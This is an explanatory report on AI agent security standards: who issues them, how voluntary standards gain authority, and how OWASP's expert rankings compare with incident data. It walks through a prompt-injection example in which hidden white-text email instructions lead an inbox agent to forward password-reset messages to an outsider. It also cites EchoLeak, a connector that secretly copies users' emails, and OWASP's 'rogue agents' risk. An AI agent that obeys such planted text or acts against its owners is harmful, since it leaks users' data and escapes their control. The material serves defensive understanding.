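# How AI agent security standards earn authority and who shapes them

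## AI agent security standards and the bodies that issue them

AI agent security standards are published documents, meant for repeated common use, that set out how to protect AI agents against attack and misuse. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, data and accounts with limited human direction. The term "standard" here includes documents that no formal body issued, so it covers a volunteer community's list of dangers as well as a numbered document from an ISO committee.

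There are many of these documents, and few are legally binding. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) compared ten that deal with one narrow matter, how to identify an agent and control what it may do. The ten ranged from login protocols to an EU regulation, and the comparison found none that covered the whole life of an agent's identity. A company that deploys agents therefore has to choose which documents to follow, usually without the time or skill to check each one line by line, and its choice depends partly on who issued them.

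### AI agents and prompt injection

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent wraps the same kind of model in ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding. The model requests a tool (a mail program, a browser, a company database), the scaffolding runs it and returns the result, and the model makes its next request. The loop runs until the task ends or something stops it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and civilian cyber defence, similarly defines agents as systems that "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". It uses the term "SI agents", for super intelligence, because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that order in September.

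An agent needs permissions to do its work, and anyone who gains control of the agent gains those permissions too. Organisations often grant them loosely. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities with their own credentials, while 45.6% run them on shared keys, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which agent did what. The effects of an agent's steps also accumulate. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) argues that a correct final answer is therefore no longer enough if the system did something unacceptable on the way to it.

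The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in what a model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and has no dependable way to keep them apart. Suppose someone asks an agent to go through their inbox and draft replies to any invoices. One email contains an instruction, hidden from the owner in white text on a white background, to find recent password-reset messages and forward them to an outside address. A chatbot with no tools might produce a strange summary of that email, but the agent can search the mailbox and send mail, so it may follow the instruction.

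Similar attacks have occurred outside the laboratory. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) cites EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made it possible to steal data through workplace assistants. Prompt injection still ranked first in OWASP's separate list of risks to language-model applications in August 2026, although *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported few actual cases. Tools can also become malicious. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark that worked properly for 15 versions, then began secretly sending copies of users' emails to an outside server.

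Bucknall and colleagues point out that many of these weaknesses have no robust technical solution yet. Standards therefore cannot simply specify a fix, and much of what they can offer is advice on limiting the damage: fewer permissions, human approval for risky actions, logs, and a way to stop the agent quickly.

### Five kinds of document

Following a standard can mean anything from reading a list in a design meeting to passing a legal conformity check, depending on the kind of document.

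A **risk list** ranks dangers by importance. The security community OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list begins with "agent goal hijack", the usual result of a successful prompt injection, and continues through tool misuse, stolen privileges and poisoned memory to "rogue agents", which act against their owners' intentions without any attacker. To follow it, a team checks its system against the ten entries and picks defences for those that apply. For the first entry, Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, recommends, for example, keeping the system's instructions apart from all external data and treating every retrieved text as untrusted until validated. Two teams can both follow the list and still build different things. Otsuka and colleagues rate it as useful for orientation, with advice on each risk but no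 access controls that a programmer could implement directly.

**Government guidance** varies more in how much it requires. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary recommendations, including limiting an agent's network access to an approved list of destinations and building a way to cut off its activity quickly. In May 2026, cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to Trent's summary, it advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and to assume unexpected behaviour until evaluation methods mature.

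The main American catalogue of security controls, NIST's SP 800-53, contains hundreds of numbered measures, and NIST is preparing "overlays" that adapt it to AI. NIST's announcement *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance tailored from a general baseline. An organisation that follows an overlay implements each control, records how it did so, and can have an assessor check the record. Two of the five overlays planned in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* concern agents, one for single agents and one for groups of them. By October 2026 the project had posted a detailed outline only for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts.

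A **protocol** is a specification of how systems exchange messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, defines one format in which agents can use outside tools. Before it, each pairing of agent and tool might need its own connector. Now a tool's owner can run a small program, called an MCP server, and any agent whose software uses the format can connect to it. Bucknall and colleagues put the number of tools above 170,000. Developers follow a protocol by writing software that sends and accepts messages in the prescribed form. If they make a mistake, they usually find out at once because the connection fails. Security provisions lack this check. The MCP specification includes a rule that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations", but it relies on developers to obtain that consent, and messages still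 flow if they don't.

A **management-system standard** applies to an organisation rather than a product. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, an organisation adopts policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own performance, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. Standards of this type leave the method open. *Part I* of a practitioners' handbook on standards law describes a similar standard, for open-source compliance, as requiring a programme to contain certain elements but leaving the details to each company. A certified company could therefore still run the inbox agent described above. Koch and Wellbrock argue that this approach is limited for agents because the ISO and NIST frameworks establish what an organisation should govern and monitor, but not where in the system to check an approval threshold or how to block an unsafe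 tool call.

The last kind is a **product standard with legal effect**. In the EU, a harmonised standard is one written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets one has a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats it as meeting the legal duties that the standard covers. A manufacturer follows such a standard by testing the product against its requirements and keeping the documentation. The nearest example for agents is the draft security standard for the EU AI Act, which covers AI systems generally and, as a draft, carries no presumption of conformity. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a sister project of the group behind the Top 10, advertises that it shaped both this draft and the international AI security standard ISO/IEC 27090.

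### The main bodies

The lawyer Bradford Biddle's widely used classification, in *No Standard for Standards* (2017), distinguishes essentially three models of standards development in the computer industry. Formal bodies have some direct or indirect government authority to make standards. Private companies or individuals set up consortia without such authority. Single-promoter standards come from one company that hopes others will adopt its design. Formal status is a poor guide to importance in this industry. Biddle's *Linux Foundation is Eating the World* cites a count of 251 standards in a laptop of around 2010, of which consortia had developed 44%, formal bodies 36% and single companies 20%. Biddle also concedes that the boundaries between the models blur. MCP, an agent standard, for example, began as a single-promoter standard and passed to a consortium 13 months later.

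Three of the bodies that matter for agents are formal:

- **ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42** is the joint committee on AI of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its members are national standards bodies, which vote on drafts. It produced ISO/IEC 42001 and companion standards on risk and impact assessment, all of them relevant to agents, though Bucknall and colleagues note that none is specifically about them.
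- **CEN-CENELEC** is the usual name for two European committees, one general and one for electrical technology, whose members are also national standards bodies. A joint technical committee of the two writes the standards meant to support the EU AI Act.
- **ETSI**, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, admits companies, universities and public agencies directly. In 2025 it published TS 104 223, a specification of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in general.

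Consortia have moved faster on agents, though the **Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF)** is a partial exception. The IETF maintains the internet's basic protocols, including those that carry and encrypt web traffic. It has no formal membership or reserved seats for governments, and anyone may join a working group. It decides by rough consensus, which means participants must address objections but need not satisfy all of them. Its work on agents was still at an early stage in spring 2026. Otsuka and colleagues examined a draft architecture for agent identity that individuals had submitted to a working group, and found that the draft's security sections were unfinished.

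The **Agentic AI Foundation** is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses many open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies founded it in December 2025, when Anthropic donated MCP to it. By September 2026 it hosted six projects, including Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents. Member companies pay different fees depending on their tier, and the eight in the top tier are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

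The **Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)** began in 2024 with many of the same companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and focuses on security practice. Its publications include principles for secure-by-design agents. CoSAI doesn't fit neatly into Biddle's scheme because companies run it like a consortium, but it is part of OASIS Open, which Biddle counts as a formal body.

Two of the most prominent issuers fit the scheme even less well. The **OWASP GenAI Security Project** belongs to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit community known since the early 2000s for its lists of web security flaws. Volunteers write its documents, and companies sponsor it. Besides the agentic Top 10, OWASP announced an Agent Control Standard in September (OWASP, 2026) and released *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for developers and defenders, on 10 November.

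The **National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)** is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It has no general power to regulate, and most of its AI documents are voluntary. Its unit for advanced AI started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The unit evaluates models and helps industry develop voluntary standards. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The unit launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Elsewhere in NIST, Harold Booth and three co-authors published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October, and on 9 November NIST (2026)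 opened a draft taxonomy of attacks, with a focus on agents, for public comment until 18 December.

| Body | Type | Who takes part | Main output bearing on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Formal | National standards bodies | ISO/IEC 42001 (AI in general) |
| CEN-CENELEC | Formal | European national standards bodies | Draft standards for the EU AI Act |
| ETSI | Formal | Companies, universities, public agencies | TS 104 223 (AI in general) |
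| IETF | Consortium | Any individual | Early drafts on agent identity |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Consortium | Mostly companies, by fee level | MCP, Agent2Agent and four other projects |
| CoSAI | Consortium inside a formal body | Companies | Principles for secure agents |
| OWASP GenAI Security Project | Open community | Volunteers, with company sponsors | Agentic Top 10, Agent Control Standard |
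| NIST, with CAISI | Government agency | Staff, with outside co-authors and public comment | Key practices, draft attack taxonomy, planned overlays |

### Four proposed sources of authority

None of these bodies can make a developer in, say, Toronto follow its advice on agents. Developers still adopt some of these documents, often without checking the content themselves, and there are four common explanations for this.

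One source of authority is the number of contributors. OWASP introduces its agentic list as the work of more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners, a number that encourages readers to trust it. Another is an open process. People may defer to a standard because anyone could take part in making it and the editors had to answer objections, as at the IETF. A third is adoption by governments, which can cite a standard in guidance, require suppliers to follow it or attach legal benefits to doing so. The fourth is backing by the companies that build agents. When OpenAI added support for MCP across its products in March 2025, developers who wanted to reach OpenAI's users had a reason to use MCP that had little to do with the quality of the specification.

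The four often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them gives a standard its authority. Anthropic's largest rival adopted MCP nine months before any organization outside Anthropic governed it, so the standing of an independent standards body cannot explain MCP's initial spread.

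## What authority means for a voluntary standard

A voluntary standard has authority when people follow it because of where it comes from, without each of them checking its content. An engineer who adopts all ten entries in OWASP's agentic Top 10 because OWASP published them is deferring to OWASP. A colleague who checks each entry against the company's incident records, and keeps only those the records support, is learning from OWASP without deferring to it. The two may build identical systems, so authority depends on people's reasons as well as their conduct, and reasons are harder to observe.

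The definition draws on political philosophy, which is mostly concerned with the state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, last revised October 2025), most theorists agree that a legitimate authority's directives give people content-independent reasons, which are reasons to comply because of who issued the directive, whatever it requires. Joseph Raz argued that these reasons are also pre-emptive, meaning they replace some of the considerations a person would otherwise weigh. When a manager assigns a task, the employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient no longer counts, but a worry that the task is dangerous may still count. Only part of this applies to voluntary standards, since nobody has a duty to use MCP. But a developer who adopts it stops comparing message formats, and can still refuse a feature that would expose customers' data.

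Philosophers also distinguish theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to act. A doctor making a diagnosis has theoretical authority. A risk list depends mainly on this kind, because readers have to believe that its ranking is roughly right. A protocol can work with practical authority alone, because developers who use MCP's message format, for example, do not have to think it is the best one available.

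Much of users' willingness to defer to a standard comes from expertise. *Global Standards in Action* (Hülsse and Kerwer, 2007) describes the view of organisation researchers in Stockholm that users accept standards because specialists wrote them and only other specialists could check them. According to these researchers, standard setters present their knowledge as expertise "to avoid argument", whereas scholars of international relations had tended to assume that experts persuade people with arguments. A user who understood the argument and agreed with it would not need to defer.

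### Five properties often confused with authority

*Best Practices for IoT Security*, a 2020 paper on the vocabulary of security advice for connected devices, separates whether advice is correct from whether it is endorsed. It notes that a formal standard need not be a good one, and that some recommendations work as requirements because of the body behind them. Agent developers can likewise follow a design whose soundness is disputed, and every server built with MCP's official software kits inherits such a design. In April 2026 the firm OX Security disclosed that these kits pass a launch command from the user's configuration to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can alter the configuration may be able to run any code. Anthropic replied that this is not a vulnerability in MCP, because configurations are supposed to be trusted and application developers are responsible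 for the safeguards.

Popularity only measures how many people use a standard. HTTP, the protocol underlying the web, was widely used as a draft before version 1.0 was published in 1996, so its early users can't have been deferring to the finished document.

A standard's authority is also separate from its legal force. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the success of internet and agent protocols to soft power and network effects, not mandates. Mandates can also fail to make people defer to a standard, as happened with OSI, the official rival to the internet's TCP/IP protocols.

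Legitimacy is the belief, or the justified claim, that a body has the right to set a standard. It makes deference more likely but does not guarantee it. The IETF's standing on internet protocols is about as strong as any body's. In 2005 it introduced DNSSEC, which adds cryptographic proof to the directory that turns domain names into addresses, but adoption remains in single digits, partly because each operator gains little until others adopt it too. Deference is also possible without legitimacy. A developer may think it wrong that two people have the final say over MCP and still install the next version, because only the version those two people's project issues counts as MCP.

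Finally, effectiveness depends on what happens after people comply. MCP's March 2025 specification relied on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets an agent's software register with a server it hasn't dealt with before. Doing this safely took expertise that many server developers lacked. Bucknall and colleagues cite tests of real servers that had implemented authorisation following the specification, in which 96.6% had a flaw in this registration step, such as one that let attackers intercept authorisation codes. The November 2025 version moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

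### Signs of authority

Deference to a standard leaves evidence, even though people's reasons for it may be hidden. Implementation in products is the easiest evidence to count and probably the weakest. Bucknall and colleagues report a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's launch, whereas the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. That count doesn't separate developers who trusted the specification's source from those who wanted access to customers or simply accepted the default in their toolkit.

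Citation in other standards is better evidence of authority, at least when the citing document requires compliance with the cited one. A mention in a bibliography is much weaker evidence. MCP's designers based its authorisation on OAuth, an existing standard for granting software access to an account, instead of devising their own scheme. A group that does this makes the security of its own standard depend on other people's work.

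Contracts and audits also show deference, though not always by the party that complies. Hülsse and Kerwer use the term third-party enforcement for cases such as a multinational company requiring its suppliers to follow ISO's quality-management standards. The supplier complies because it wants the contract, while the buyer defers to ISO by accepting conformity with the standard instead of inspecting in detail how each supplier works.

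The clearest sign that a voluntary standard has authority is that people who disagree with its content still follow it, because agreement can't explain their compliance. A security team might believe that tool misuse is a greater danger than goal hijack and still arrange its annual report in OWASP's order. Governments sometimes behave similarly. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, issues recommendations against money laundering, and some states profit from the lax rules it wants them to tighten. Hülsse and Kerwer judge its sanctions too weak to count as coercion. They argue that countries with no part in writing the rules found them easier to accept from experts than from foreign politicians. But the task force briefly kept a blacklist of uncooperative countries, so expertise may not explain all of the compliance.

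### Types of legitimacy

Two classifications help sort claims that a standards body is legitimate. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed one for the European Union, and Vivien Schmidt later extended it. A body has input legitimacy when the views of the people affected feed into its decisions, and output legitimacy when the results serve those people's interests. Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is transparent and whether anyone can hold the decision-makers to account.

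Bucknall and colleagues apply these terms to MCP and reach a mixed assessment. Anyone can contribute to the project, which supports its input legitimacy, but influence over the Agentic AI Foundation is concentrated in its highest membership tier. The foundation's charter caps that tier at eight companies, each with a seat on the governing board, while all the members in the next tier share one seat and the lower tiers have none. On throughput, MCP is developed in the open, but its two lead maintainers hold their posts for life, only they can propose changes to its governance, and the community has no procedure for removing them.

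Bucknall and colleagues do not judge output. Their evidence is mixed, since MCP has made a very large number of tools usable by different agents but has also spread the registration flaw. They mention a possible trade-off, in which concentrated control might help MCP's leaders impose security features that a looser community would argue over for years. Schmidt's view is less favourable to that trade-off, because she holds that a poor process can undermine confidence in good results.

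The second classification is based on why an audience accepts an organisation as legitimate. Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) distinguishes three types. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on approval of what the organisation is or does, and cognitive legitimacy on how comprehensible the organisation is and how far people take it for granted. Reinecke, van Bommel and Spicer describe cognitive legitimacy in terms of the unspoken assumptions people use to place an organisation in a familiar category.

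MCP has clear pragmatic legitimacy because it spares developers the work of building separate connectors. Its moral legitimacy is more open to dispute. Moving the protocol from Anthropic to a foundation made it look more neutral, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that the move left the lifetime posts in place. As for cognitive legitimacy, MCP's promoters compare it to a USB-C port, which puts an unfamiliar protocol into a familiar category, and its stewards already speak of it as becoming critical infrastructure.

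These grounds don't support authority equally well. A developer who uses MCP only to reach customers isn't deferring to anyone, and will stop using it when the customers do. Cognitive legitimacy is closer to authority, because people who take a standard for granted no longer ask whether to follow it. That also makes it risky for security, because someone needs to keep asking whether the standard should be followed.

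### Endorsement as coordination

With protocols, a body's endorsement can change behaviour even if nobody trusts its technical judgement. A small model shows how. Users choose between standard A, with a quality of 3, and standard B, with a quality of 5. Each standard also gives its users a benefit of 10 times the share of other users who choose it. If *s* is the share that a user expects A to have, A is worth 3 + 10*s* and B is worth 5 + 10(1 − *s*). The two are equal when

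3 + 10*s* = 5 + 10(1 − *s*), so 20*s* = 12 and *s* = 0.6.

A user therefore picks A, the worse standard, whenever its expected share exceeds 60%.

| Expected share for A | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 15 | B |
| 50% | 8 | 10 | B |
| 60% | 9 | 9 | Either |
| 70% | 10 | 8 | A |
| 100% | 13 | 5 | A |

Suppose everyone expects an even split and is about to pick B. Then a trusted body endorses A, everyone's estimate of A's share rises to 70%, and they all pick A. The choice looks sensible afterwards because anyone who switched to B alone would drop from 13 to 5, but they would all have had 15 if they had all picked B. Users only had to believe that others would follow the endorsement, whether or not they thought the body had judged quality well. An endorsement of B can also lead users to the better standard, by lowering their estimate of A's share below 60%.

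The more users gain from matching one another, the more an endorsement can help a worse standard. If *n* is that gain, which is 10 in the example, the threshold is 1/2 + (5 − 3)/(2*n*). With *n* = 4 it rises to 75%, and if *n* is less than 2, no expectation makes A worth choosing. Protocols have a high *n*, because a connector is of little use when nobody else's agent can talk to it. Risk lists have a low *n*, because two companies that use different lists lose little more than a shared vocabulary. OWASP's endorsement therefore has to work mostly by convincing readers that the list is sound, which is harder to do with a name alone.

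In the model, all users are the same size, but in practice a single large platform company can shift the expected share by itself. The model also assumes that everyone chooses once and from scratch, whereas real users often have to switch from something already installed. IPv6, which the IETF standardised in 1998 to replace the internet's older addressing system, still serves only about half of internet users because the two are incompatible and early adopters bore heavy costs. The model also leaves out developers who avoid the choice by supporting both standards.

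The model also assumes that quality is fixed and known, although the quality of a security standard is hard to judge and changes as attackers find new methods. It leaves out harm to outsiders, so the people whose data a badly secured agent leaks have no effect on which standard wins. It also doesn't explain why users trust the body, or what they do when two respected bodies endorse different standards.

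### Whether standards bodies confer importance or select it

If users in the example already expected 70% of others to pick A, everyone would adopt A with or without the endorsement. An observer who saw a respected body endorse the standard and the whole market adopt it could still easily credit the body with the result.

In *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard-Setting Organizations* (2008), the economists Rysman and Simcoe used patents to try to separate the two explanations. Participants in a standards body usually have to disclose any patents they hold that a proposed standard might use. Rysman and Simcoe collected 1,664 disclosures, filed between 1971 and 2006, from four bodies: the IETF, the engineers' association IEEE, the American National Standards Institute and the International Telecommunication Union. The disclosures yielded 724 US patents. They then counted how often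 later patents cited those patents, a common measure of an invention's significance.

The disclosed patents averaged 22.3 citations each, against 9.9 for an equal number of patents from the same technology classes and application years. Much of this lead existed before disclosure, when the patents later disclosed were already cited at roughly twice the average rate. The standards bodies were therefore choosing or attracting technologies that were already important.

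To estimate what standardisation added, Rysman and Simcoe set the comparison group aside and followed each disclosed patent over time. Companies had disclosed their patents at different ages, so the researchers could separate the effect of disclosure from the usual rise and fall of citations as a patent ages. On the simplest estimate, citations rose by 19% after disclosure, or by 47% when the researchers excluded the two years just before disclosure, when a committee may already be discussing the technology. In a further calculation that restored the comparison group, they attributed about 80% of the gap between disclosed and average patents to selection and 20% to disclosure.

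Rysman and Simcoe are cautious about calling the increase causal. Committees might pick technologies just as they take off, in which case the citations would have risen anyway. But citations to the disclosed patents showed no clear upward trend between five and two years before disclosure. The disclosure letters also don't reliably show whether a standard was ever finished or whether it included a given patent.

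Citations are also an imperfect measure. A patent may gain them because disclosure publicised it, because its owner promised to license it on reasonable terms, or because it connects with many other products. Rysman and Simcoe checked for the effect of publicity by looking at companies' citations of their own patents, which the companies presumably already knew about. These citations rose by a similar amount, but the increase was not statistically significant. Even a perfect count would show only that later inventors found a technology relevant to their work, not whether anyone followed the standard or did so without checking it.

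*The Link Between Standardization and Economic Growth* (2022), which calls the existing evidence on the impact of standards scant, contrasts Rysman and Simcoe's result with the long-standing worry that standards lock industries into inferior technology. The result only partly addresses that worry, because Rysman and Simcoe made their comparison with average patents, not with the options the committees rejected. The committees could therefore have chosen important technologies without choosing the best ones. In the worked example, A becomes the important standard once everyone has adopted it, even though it is the worse of the two options.

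A larger follow-up, *Disclosure rules and declared essential patents* (Bekkers, Catalini and colleagues, 2023), covered thirteen standards bodies and found a smaller effect. Simcoe was a co-author, so this was not an independent replication. Compared with randomly chosen patents, the disclosed patents already had many more citations before disclosure and showed no further increase afterwards. The researchers then matched each disclosed patent with one that had the same number of citations two years before the disclosure. Relative to these matches, citations rose by 12%, or by about 5% after adjusting for lasting differences between individual patents.

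The average combines very different results from different standards bodies. At ETSI, citations fell after disclosure, and when Bekkers and colleagues left ETSI out, the estimated increase was about four times as large. ETSI requires companies to name specific patents, which may lead them to list many that the final standard doesn't need. Bekkers and colleagues cite a study by Brachtendorf and co-authors that supports this explanation. It found that ETSI patents whose wording closely resembled the standard gained citations after disclosure, while those with less similar wording lost them.

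The two studies suggest that endorsement adds something, but less than the head start the endorsed technologies already had. The boost may be even smaller for younger bodies, since Rysman and Simcoe note that the four bodies they studied are among the most influential in the world. MCP had a similar head start when it joined the Agentic AI Foundation, so its use since then is weak evidence of the foundation's authority. A better test would be whether developers adopt a new and inconvenient security requirement faster after the foundation endorses it than they adopt comparable requirements that no body has endorsed.

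## Contributor numbers and reputations

When OWASP (2025) released its agentic Top 10, it published a remark by team member Idan Habler, who called the list "powerful because of the community that supports it, not just the content". His remark expresses the common belief that people should follow a standard because many others worked on it.

The history of protocols gives some reason to doubt that a protocol needs many contributors to spread. Bucknall and colleagues recount that an informal group of graduate students designed the first protocol linking host computers on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. OSI, which failed to spread, had national delegations, and reconciling their interests made its specifications so complex that engineers found it hard to build compatible products. Contributor numbers might matter more for a risk list, which works only if readers believe it.

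### What OWASP counts

OWASP has given several figures for the people behind its AI security work. The figure of over 100 in the press release for the agentic Top 10 covers "security researchers, industry practitioners, user organizations" and technology providers, so it seems to mix individuals with organisations. When the list was released, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who led the work, credited hundreds of experts and thousands of comments. A month later, in *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) again cited hundreds of contributors, but named a core team of nine and a review board of eleven.

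These figures can all be true, because "contributor" covers both a person who left one comment on a public draft and a person who edited the text for a year. The wider GenAI Security Project has also advertised more than 600 contributors from at least 18 countries. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced in a headline that its community had passed 30,000 members, and explained further down that these were members on LinkedIn. This largest figure is the least informative, because people can join a LinkedIn group without working on any document.

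The OWASP AI Exchange, the sister project that helped shape the draft EU security standard, credits people differently. Its contributors' page names 83 people from 25 countries, nearly all with a note of what they did. One added a section on selective amnesia, another mapped the material to ISO/IEC 42001, and another redesigned the contributors' page. Seventeen helped review the EU draft in summer 2026, and twelve of them have no other contribution listed. The notes show that the 83 did very unequal amounts of work, which a total alone would hide. At least three of the 83, including Sotiropoulos, also worked on the agentic Top 10, so adding the two projects' totals would count some people twice.

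| Figure | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| 9 | Core team of the agentic Top 10 |
| 11 | Its expert review board |
| 83 | Named contributors to the AI Exchange |
| Over 100 | People and organisations that gave input to the agentic Top 10 |
| "Hundreds" | Contributors to the agentic Top 10, on a looser count |
| More than 600 | Contributors to the GenAI Security Project as a whole |
| 30,000 | The project's members on LinkedIn |

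At least ten of the 19 endorsements in OWASP's press release for the agentic list came from people who had helped write or review the list. They know it well, but their praise adds little because they had already shown that they thought it good enough to put their names to.

### When numbers are evidence

The best-known argument for trusting large groups is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, that probability is more than one half, and the members' errors are independent, meaning one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. By the theorem, the majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

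The effect is strong even when the members aren't especially accurate. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. On these assumptions, "over 100 experts" would be an excellent reason to accept a list without checking it.

Now suppose that the 101 voters don't form their own views. Each follows one of five opinion leaders, who have about 20 followers apiece and are themselves independent and right 60% of the time. Whichever answer at least three leaders choose will win the vote, so the chance of a correct result is the chance that three, four or five of them are right:

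10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08 ≈ 0.68.

The group of 101 now does no better than a group of five. In general, if any two voters' errors have a correlation of *r*, *n* voters give a result about as steady as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent voters would. With *r* = 0.2, roughly the value in the example, 101 voters are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and 30,000 are equivalent to 5.0. When errors are this correlated, adding more people of the same kind achieves almost nothing, but adding one person with a separate source of information would help a good deal.

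Security experts could make the same mistakes for many reasons. They read the same incident reports and attend the same conferences, and some work for companies that sell protection against the risks they are ranking. Many learned the subject from earlier OWASP lists. When practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, they may have been right each time, or the earlier lists may have influenced the later votes. Contributors who draft with the same few AI models may also pick up the same errors from them. The AI Exchange requires contributors to label any substantial help from AI.

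For a similar reason, agreement between standards bodies can be less independent than it looks. Sotiropoulos co-leads the agentic Top 10, represented OWASP in the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, and wrote the guide to a British government code that is now part of ETSI's baseline requirements. Matt Saner of AWS sits on both the Top 10's review board and the board of CoSAI. If OWASP, ETSI and CoSAI recommend the same control, a reader should not count that as three separate judgements.

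Correlation can result from good judgement. Experts who discuss a draft may converge because one of them has pointed out a real flaw, which makes each more likely to be right even as their errors become more alike. The theorem also implies that if members are right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so a large group with a shared blind spot is more reliably wrong than one person.

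### Why a ranking is harder than a verdict

Voters deciding whether tool misuse is a greater danger than privilege abuse have no single fact to get right, unlike jurors deciding whether a defendant did something. The answer depends on whether "greater" means more frequent, more harmful or harder to prevent, and on whose systems are at risk. The categories also overlap. In the inbox attack described earlier, the attacker hijacks the agent's goal and the agent then misuses its mail tool, so a voter could reasonably attribute the attack to either goal hijacking or tool misuse.

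Even when voters agree on what they are ranking, their votes may not add up to a coherent order. Suppose three equal groups of experts rank three risks as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal hijack | Tool misuse | Privilege abuse |
| 2 | Tool misuse | Privilege abuse | Goal hijack |
| 3 | Privilege abuse | Goal hijack | Tool misuse |

Two-thirds of the experts place goal hijack above tool misuse, two-thirds place tool misuse above privilege abuse, and two-thirds place privilege abuse above goal hijack. A majority will therefore disagree with part of any ranking the organisers publish. Condorcet discovered this problem, and adding more experts does not solve it if their preferences split in the same proportions.

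Some disputes about rankings reflect disagreement about what security work is for. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objected to OWASP's list for language-model applications ranking "excessive agency" highly in 2026. The term means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Maccherone told the security company ReversingLabs that a system needs agency to find and repair its own flaws, so restricting it could make the system less secure. Counting votes can show how many people share this view without settling whether they are right.

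Deciding whether a risk belongs on a list is easier than ranking it, because the decision is close to a yes-or-no question. A large and varied group is also more likely to think of a danger that a small one would miss. A large number of contributors is therefore better evidence that a list includes every important risk than that it ranks them correctly. A team that uses all ten entries as a checklist loses little if the fourth and fifth are in the wrong order.

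### A vote tested against incidents

When OWASP prepared the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, the older companion to the agentic list, it could compare experts' opinions with evidence. OWASP (2026) again credits hundreds of AI security experts, but this time the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for software classifiers to assign them to a category. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that it had enough data to influence the list.

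The vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders did not want one unusual year of incidents to overturn practitioners' judgement, but they considered a quarter enough to move an entry noticeably when the vote and the incidents differed widely.

The vote and the records matched closely on sensitive information disclosure, which stayed second, and on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by a company that sells security testing, describes two large disagreements:

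- **Prompt injection** came first in the vote, but on incident counts alone it would not have made the top ten.
- **Misinformation**, meaning false output that people or other software then rely on, came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. It rose from ninth place to seventh.

Misinformation may be an example of the shared blind spot. Invicti suggests that practitioners were still thinking of a chatbot whose user reads a wrong answer, whereas an agent may act on the answer before anyone reads it. For example, a false report of a software flaw can lead to an urgent ticket and take up three hours of an engineer's time. Many voters may instead have understood this and considered misinformation a quality problem rather than a security problem.

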